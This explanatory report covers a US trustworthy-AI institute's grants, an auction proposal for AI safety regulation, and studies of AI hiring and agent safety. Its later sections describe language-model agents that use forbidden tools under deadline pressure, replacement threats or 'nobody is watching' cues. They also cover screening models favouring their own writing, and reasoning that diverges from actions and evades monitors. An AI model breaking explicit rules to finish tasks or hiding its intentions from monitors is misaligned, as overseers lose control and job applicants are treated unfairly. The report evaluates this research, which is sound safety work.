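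This result is awkward for an institute that wants public participation to produce justified trust, because people's trust in a system rose after they helped examine it, even though the system had not changed.

### Public audits and mock juries

The third round of seed grants included two projects that could address the problem. TRAILS (2025) announced the round's seven grants on July 22. They ranged from $50,000 to $150,000 and totalled just over $750,000. Aviv, Tolsdorf and Mazurek received one to build an open-source auditing tool that lets people and organisations test a language model for the properties that matter to them. For example, a school might check how a chatbot answers pupils who write in a second language, and a housing charity might vary the name in a tenant's question. A tool that suggests such comparisons would give users some of the method that the 254 participants lacked.

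Lovely-Frances Domingo, Maria Isabel Magaña Arango, Sander Schulhoff and Daniel Greene, all of Maryland, planned public red-teaming competitions. Participants would look for vulnerabilities, biases and other safety problems, and the researchers would study how social circumstances and taking part affect participants' trust in generative AI. After the 2026 study, a rise in trust would be unsurprising and hard to interpret. The team would learn more by also measuring whether participants got better at predicting when a model would fail.

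The third project concerns copyright. An artist who sues over an AI-generated image in the United States generally must persuade a court that it is "substantially similar" to protected parts of her work. The company may reply that its use was fair because it transformed the original into something new. Reyna and Sarah Edelson of Cornell, with Brauneis, planned three sets of experiments on how potential jurors make these judgments.

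The team would vary the kind of similarity in descriptions of copyright cases. Two works can share a gist, which courts call "total concept and feel", or verbatim details. For example, two paintings of a lonely lighthouse might have the same mood but no details in common, or they might have the same distinctive window in otherwise different scenes. The team would also vary how they explain the computer's transformation of the original. They would then measure how similar and how transformed the works seemed, how much participants trusted what they had been told about, and which personal differences affected the answers.

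If fuzzy-trace theory is right, adults should give more weight to shared gist than to shared detail. A technical explanation might therefore sway a verdict mainly through its conclusion, such as "the model only learned from the picture" or "the model copied it". The experiments will need to keep any mention of AI the same across conditions, because jurors may judge the same picture more harshly if they think a machine made it.

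The competitions and jury experiments do not appear to have produced published results by December 2026. The 2026 probing study is the closest published work to the auditing tool, but the earlier grant funded it. The other four grants covered AI literacy among families, tests that compare people and models on visual questions, what AI governance can learn from older safety systems, and the use of language models to study evacuation decisions in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

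### An auction for safer models

Audits can reveal a problem, but a company still needs a reason to fix it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), from Furong Huang's group at Maryland, proposes an auction that rewards companies for safer AI. The University of Maryland publicised the idea in March 2025 in *Harnessing Market Forces*. Huang belongs to TRAILS, but the paper credits the Pentagon, another NSF grant and several companies, so this is a member's work rather than the institute's.

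Under the scheme, a regulator sets a minimum safety score and bars any model below it. It also offers a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, for models that do especially well. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits the model by a deadline. This spending is its "bid". The money goes to the company's own engineers and suppliers, not to the regulator, and the company cannot recover it if the model fails. Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers also pay their bids.

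The regulator scores the models and rejects those below the minimum. It pairs the rest at random, and the safer model in each pair wins the premium. Both models in a pair may go on sale.

If there is only a minimum, a company gains nothing by exceeding it, so it spends exactly what the minimum costs. With a premium as well, any company could win it by spending slightly more if all the others stopped at the minimum. Every company stopping there therefore cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which no company gains by changing its own plan.

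Suppose the minimum costs *p* to reach, a company values the premium at *v*, and *F*(*v*) is the share of competitors who value it less. If companies that value the premium more also spend more, this company beats a random rival with probability *F*(*v*). It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected premium. That gives the paper's formula for the best bid,

*b*(*v*) = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*.

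The last two terms together are positive whenever the premium is worth something to the company and some rivals value it less.

In an example with two companies, reaching the minimum costs $40 million. Neither company knows the other's finances, but both know that companies' valuations of the premium are spread evenly between zero and $20 million. The formula, in millions of dollars, is then 40 + *v*²/40.

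| $ million | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of selling the model | 60 | 39 |
| Value of the premium | 16 | 8 |
| Best bid | 46.4 | 41.6 |
| Chance of beating a random rival | 80% | 40% |
| Expected gain | 26.4 | 0.6 |
| Actual result when A meets B | 29.6 | −2.6 |

Company A could have spent $40 million and made a sure profit of $20 million, but it expects more by competing. Spending $50 million would guarantee the premium and leave it with $26 million, slightly less than its expected gain. Company B would have stayed out under a simple minimum, because it would have spent $40 million to earn $39 million. It enters for the chance of a premium, and then loses. Some of the extra participation therefore comes from companies gambling on the premium. Bornstein and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by repeating the random pairing many times or by sharing out the premium according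 to rank.

They report that the auction raises spending on compliance by more than 20% and participation by more than 15% compared with a simple minimum. Both figures come from calculations with assumed distributions of company values, and no real company took part. The spending gain also depends on the cost of meeting the minimum. With evenly spread values, the paper's formulas put the gain at about 19% when that cost is a quarter of the highest possible total value, 12% when it is half, and 10% when it is three-quarters.

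Spending more does not necessarily make AI proportionately safer. In the paper's test, the researchers trained image classifiers on data with a growing share of a minority group. Raising that share from 10% to 15% cut a measure of unfairness from 22.3 to 19.0, but raising it from 45% to 50% cut it only from 9.8 to 9.4. An auction that pushes already careful companies to do a little more might therefore improve safety very little.

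### Can a regulator score safety as one number?

The auction works only if the regulator can tell which of two models is safer. Suppose one model scores 95 for privacy and 60 for refusing to help with weapons, while another scores 75 on both. With equal weights, the first wins by 77.5 to 75. If the weapons score counts double, the second wins by 75 to about 72. The result depends on the weights, and choosing them is a political judgment that can't be settled mathematically.

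Bornstein and colleagues reply that regulators already use single numbers, for example by requiring N95 masks to filter at least 95% of airborne particles. A regulator could combine several measures with weights, and developers already train language models using a single reward score. The researchers also point to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies by averaging expert assessments. They say broad grades would be enough where a precise score is impossible, since the auction only requires a ranking.

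This answers the practical objection better than the deeper one. Unlike a mask, which has one main job, a model can fail in many unrelated ways, so a good average score can hide a disastrous weakness. A sensible fix would be to set a separate minimum score for each serious danger and use the combined score only to award the premium. Companies would still have a strong reason to train their models for the test, and a capable model might behave better when tested than in use. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of a reliable evaluation to future work, but suggest using access to the models, audits and the threat of legal action.

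In TRAILS's *Harnessing Market Forces*, Huang said the group had proved "that responsible AI can be incentivized mathematically". The proof shows how profit-seeking companies would behave in the model if the score were sound. According to the same article, though, the scheme still needs a regulator and agreed ways to measure safety. The group returned to the idea in *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2026), reporting the same main gains.

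### A conference on work and a new account of the mission

Measurement was also a main topic at TRAILSCon 2025, the institute's first major conference, which George Washington University hosted in February. More than 350 people attended the two-day event on "AI at Work", according to TRAILS (2025). Speakers from Cornell, NIST, Microsoft and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how to evaluate AI systems in ways that people can understand and use. One argument was that consistent benchmarks would help researchers and help the public see which tasks a tool can do and how well.

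Aaronson said she was usually not optimistic but took hope because the debate about work was happening early. Broniatowski worried that people who don't trust AI won't adopt it, or will fear that others may impose it on them. If they trusted it, he argued, they could help developers build tools that suit their needs. TRAILS reported no joint statement or recommendations from the event.

His emphasis on adoption reappeared in July, in the announcement of the third round of grants. Daumé said that people who don't trust AI "won't want to use it", and TRAILS said it wanted AI practice that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. In January 2024, TRAILS had presented its first grants as a way to bring a greater diversity of stakeholders into AI. The projects themselves changed less. Participatory design was still one of the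 four research areas, and the new grants included work with young people, parents and teachers.

The new wording came three months after NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including many on diversity and misinformation. TRAILS gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the cuts prompted it. The institute's main award seems to have survived the cuts, since NSF had committed most of the money by September 2025, with more than half of the term left.

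## 2026: hiring bias, safety tests and the record in Washington

In 2026 TRAILS publicised two 2025 papers that its members had worked on, both about what AI models do when people let them make decisions. One tested models that screen job applicants, and the other tested whether models break safety rules to finish a task. The institute also spent some of its own money in 2026 on 11 small outreach awards and a fourth round of seed grants.

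### Do hiring models favour their own writing?

Many job applicants now polish their résumés with language models, and many employers use the models to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) asked whether a model that screens résumés favours the ones it wrote. Jiannan Xu is a doctoral student at Maryland's business school and an active TRAILS researcher, according to TRAILS's article *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*. The article describes Li and Jiang only as alumni of the school, so the study is best treated as the work of a TRAILS member.

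The team started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They removed the short summary at the top of each one and had nine models write replacements from the rest of the résumé. They then gave each model two summaries of the same person in random order, its own and the human one, and asked it to choose the stronger. They left out the rest of the résumé, which was the same for both.

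Xu and colleagues measured bias as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other, so a model with no preference scores zero. Eight of the nine models scored between 26 and 98 percentage points.

Some of that preference could be deserved, since a model may write a better summary than the applicant did, so the researchers adjusted for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still had gaps of 67 to 82 points. Those gaps mean they would pick their own summary over an equally good human one 84% to 91% of the time. TRAILS's article incorrectly reports the gap as the share of picks, 67% to 82%, which understates the finding.

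Word-use statistics can't fully measure the quality of a summary, so the team also asked people to judge a small sample of the pairs. Each of the three models checked this way tended to choose its own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better.

It is less clear that the models favoured their own summaries over those of other models. When the same three models compared their summaries with each other's, the adjusted gaps were much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over those of Meta's LLaMA 3.3. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and LLaMA showed little preference. When human judgments of quality replaced the statistical adjustment, only LLaMA showed a significant bias, favouring its own summaries by 13 points over GPT-4o's. Most of the bias against human writers therefore looks like a general preference for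 machine-written prose. An applicant might get much of the advantage from any leading chatbot, without knowing which one the employer uses.

### What it could cost applicants

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten résumés, which included a human and an AI version for each of five candidates. An unbiased model would choose two of each on average. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gaps were among the largest in sales and accounting and among the smallest in agriculture and car repair.

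If those figures are ratios, AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. The paper elsewhere uses "more likely" to mean a difference in percentage points, and the effect would be larger if it means that here.

Half of the simulated applicants had used the screening model to write their summaries. If nearly all applicants used it, they would gain little over one another, and most of the harm would fall on the few who still wrote their own. No real employer took part, and the models are now old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

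The team tried two remedies. They told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each summary, and they had it vote alongside two small models that showed little or no bias. For comparison, the last column below shows the calculated result when two coin tosses replace the small models.

| Gap in favour of own summary, in points | No remedy | Told to ignore the source | Vote with two small models | Vote with two coin tosses |
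|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

Two coin flips voting alongside the main model would overrule it only when both went against it, a quarter of the time. That alone would halve any gap, but it would also overrule the model in a quarter of the cases where it was right. The small models reduced bias somewhat more than coin flips would, but Xu and colleagues do not report whether the panel was still good at picking the stronger summary. An employer might do better to hide the summary from the model, since the summary was the only part of the résumé that differed and the applicant's jobs and qualifications appear elsewhere.

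### Will a model break a rule to finish a job?

Furong Huang's group at Maryland conducted the second study with the data company Scale AI and others. TRAILS publicised it in *Study: Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards*, which first ran in Maryland Today in December 2025, and in an April 2026 article about Meta's use of the test. Huang is a core faculty member of TRAILS, but neither article describes the project as TRAILS-funded.

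In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure what a model would do if it had dangerous tools, rather than what it can do. They ran models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The tasks cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources without permission.

Suppose an agent has to retrieve some logs. It has an approved tool for this and a forbidden one that gets the logs by giving the agent access rights it should not have. The agent's instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The approved tool then fails every time, with a message that the fault is in the underlying system, not in the agent's request.

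If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives messages that put it under growing pressure. A deadline might shrink from months to less than an hour, and the senders might change from automated systems to senior executives. In other versions, the messages threaten to replace the agent, offer it more power or suggest that nobody is watching. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or after 12 messages. The tools are simulated, so no harm occurs.

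The score is the share of runs in which the model uses the forbidden tool at least once. Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models on 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure. They repeated the test with harmless-sounding names for the forbidden tools. For example, they renamed "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode" but kept its function and warning the same.

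| Used the forbidden tool | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2% | 11% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 47% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8% | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 79% | 84% |
| Average of all 12 models | 19% | 47% | 64% |

When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average, so a failure to recognize the rule does not explain these results. Some models also seem to have relied heavily on the tool's name. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini used it nearly four times as often, even though the warning was still there.

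### What the scores mean

Sehwag and colleagues describe the two tools as equally effective, but only the forbidden one works in the test runs. A high score therefore means that a model will break a known rule rather than leave the job unfinished, not that it prefers a harmful method when a safe one is available. The result is still useful because software also fails and managers also set deadlines in real workplaces.

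The effect of pressure is harder to isolate because each message also gives the model another chance to give in. With a constant 5% chance of yielding at each of the 13 stages, including the one before any pressure, about 49% of runs would end in a violation even if the messages had no effect. But the models tended to yield early, often immediately after a message, which suggests that pressure matters. A comparison with neutral reminders, such as "please continue", would show how much.

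These results bear on the argument about extinction that divided commentators in 2023. People who worry about advanced AI argue that a capable system could, without any malice, treat safety rules as obstacles to its goal. The agents here had ordinary workplace tasks, and many of them overrode an explicit prohibition to complete one. Sceptics can reply that the scenarios are artificial and that a model may act differently if it suspects a test, but it might also behave better under test than in use. The results are a good reason to take the worry seriously, and they show that a developer cannot treat a model's correct answers about the rules as evidence that it will follow them.

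The publicity made stronger claims. Shayan Shabihi, a Maryland doctoral student who co-led the study, told TRAILS that "we can prevent a doomsday scenario" because the work makes the problem measurable. But measuring the problem doesn't fix it, and nobody yet knows how closely the benchmark, which measures how often models break rules in simulations, reflects their behaviour in real jobs. The same article says agents sometimes copied their code onto private computers worldwide, which could easily mislead readers because it happened only in the simulation.

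### Meta's test of Muse Spark

According to TRAILS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model*, Meta's scientists used PropensityBench to test Muse Spark, a model that handles text, images, video and audio, before its release in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says Scale AI ran the test. Muse Spark used the forbidden tool in 24.5% of runs. Scale AI had not tested the rival models Meta used for comparison elsewhere in the report, but the most recent models on its leaderboard, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 34.3% and 52.9%. GPT-5.2's score is more than three times that of o3, an older OpenAI model, so newer models do not necessarily do better on this test.

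Deadlines were the most effective kind of pressure on Muse Spark, but the findings on monitoring are more important. Developers can look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this method alone missed a quarter of the cases in which Muse Spark misbehaved. The model's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time. A company that uses such a model as an agent should therefore monitor its actions as well as its reasoning.

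It is less clear how much the test influenced the release. Meta reports the score in a chapter on model behaviour, separate from its assessment of the catastrophic risks that its release framework covers, and gives no pass mark. Still, Meta published an unflattering score from a test that university researchers helped design, which gives outsiders a baseline for its next model.

### Awards to communities and a fourth round of grants

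On March 11, 2026, TRAILS announced 11 Broader Impact Awards of up to $25,000 each, or at most $275,000 in total. According to George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026), they support projects that help "diverse stakeholder communities" engage with AI and influence its future. The language of diversity was less prominent in the July 2025 grant announcement, but it still appears in this one. The awards are small, but they may suit a community group better than a much larger research grant.

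The fourth round of seed grants followed on August 5, with five grants of $40,000 to $160,000 totaling just over $515,000 (Ventsias, 2026). One team will look for signs of trust and doubt in the words survey respondents use about AI, which could reveal distinctions that a rating from 1 to 5 misses. Another will work on AI for drones that have to react to unexpected obstacles in cities. A third will create four courses on responsible AI in public health. Students will help design the courses, giving them a more direct role in decisions than participants had in most of the earlier projects.

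Broniatowski and Reyna will study trust after AI failures. They plan to use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, to examine why people react differently to the same failure. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, one person might see proof of corporate recklessness and another a rare fault in a technology that saves lives. The researchers will study how values shape these reactions and whether an explanation suited to a person's worldview rebuilds trust better than technical detail does.

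This follows from Reyna's theory that people decide mainly on the gist. The risk, as with any persuasive gist, is that an explanation that fits someone's values could restore their trust in a car that is still faulty. The experiments would be more useful if they included both repaired and unrepaired systems, because a good explanation should raise trust only in the repaired ones.

### What the seed programme adds up to

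| Round | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | $1.5 million | $188,000 |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
| July 2025 | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | $515,000 | $103,000 |
| All rounds | 25 | $3.45 million | $138,000 |

The programme has awarded about 17% of the institute's $20 million, or at most about 16% if the $150,000 limit that TRAILS gave for first-round grants is right.

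TRAILS says the grants are meant to start collaborations, produce early results and help teams compete for larger funding. Published results include the first-round work on smoking advice and on how users see chatbots. As an example of larger funding, the institute has pointed to the $4.5 million classroom project, though that team had substantial support from elsewhere. The announcement of the fourth round lists no results from the first three. The programme would be much easier to judge if TRAILS listed what each of the 20 earlier grants produced, including those without results.

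### Participation and policy

The institute has had several kinds of contact with policymakers. In February 2024 the University of Maryland joined the federal AI Safety Institute Consortium. A year later TRAILS publicised the role of Peng Wei, an engineer at George Washington University, in AI safety discussions before the Paris AI summit. On March 4 and 5, 2026, people from government, industry and universities met in Washington for TRAILSCon 2026, the institute's second conference. One speaker, Zoe Szajnfarber, is senior adviser on AI policy to the president of George Washington University, according to GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026).

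Daumé opened the conference with a five-year-old's definition of "trusted", which was "is there to help me". The definition adds to the institute's usual account of trust, because an accurate system can still serve someone else's interests. For example, a tenant-screening model might predict missed rent very well without helping the tenant.

Michael Madaio, a Google researcher, told the conference about workshops he and his colleagues held in three South Asian countries to work out how to judge AI-generated images of local culture. An outside evaluator may accept a picture because the landmark is in the right country and miss clothing or symbols that do not belong there. The workshops led to five new measures of quality, so the participants helped decide what counts as a good image. TRAILS says participation should have this kind of influence, though the work was Google's and not the institute's.

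In a 2023 paper on public participation in national policy, Aaronson and Adam Zable examined how 68 countries and the European Union wrote their AI strategies. They looked at whether governments informed and consulted their citizens and, more importantly, whether officials responded to the comments they received, since a government can invite comments and then ignore them. They concluded that governments were missing a chance to build trust because they didn't involve a broader range of people.

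One of the new seed grants will fund case studies of local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., on similar questions. Joseph Dunne of George Washington, with Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of Maryland, will ask how officials define trustworthy AI, how they involve the public in decisions about using it, and who answers for mistakes. They also plan to write practical guidance for cities and counties elsewhere.

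Local government is a good place to study this because researchers can follow a single decision from start to finish. Suppose a county wants software to rank requests for housing repairs, and residents object that it favours people who complain often. The researchers could compare the contract before and after the public meeting to see whether the ranking rule changed. They could also find out whether the county could still realistically cancel the purchase when it consulted residents.
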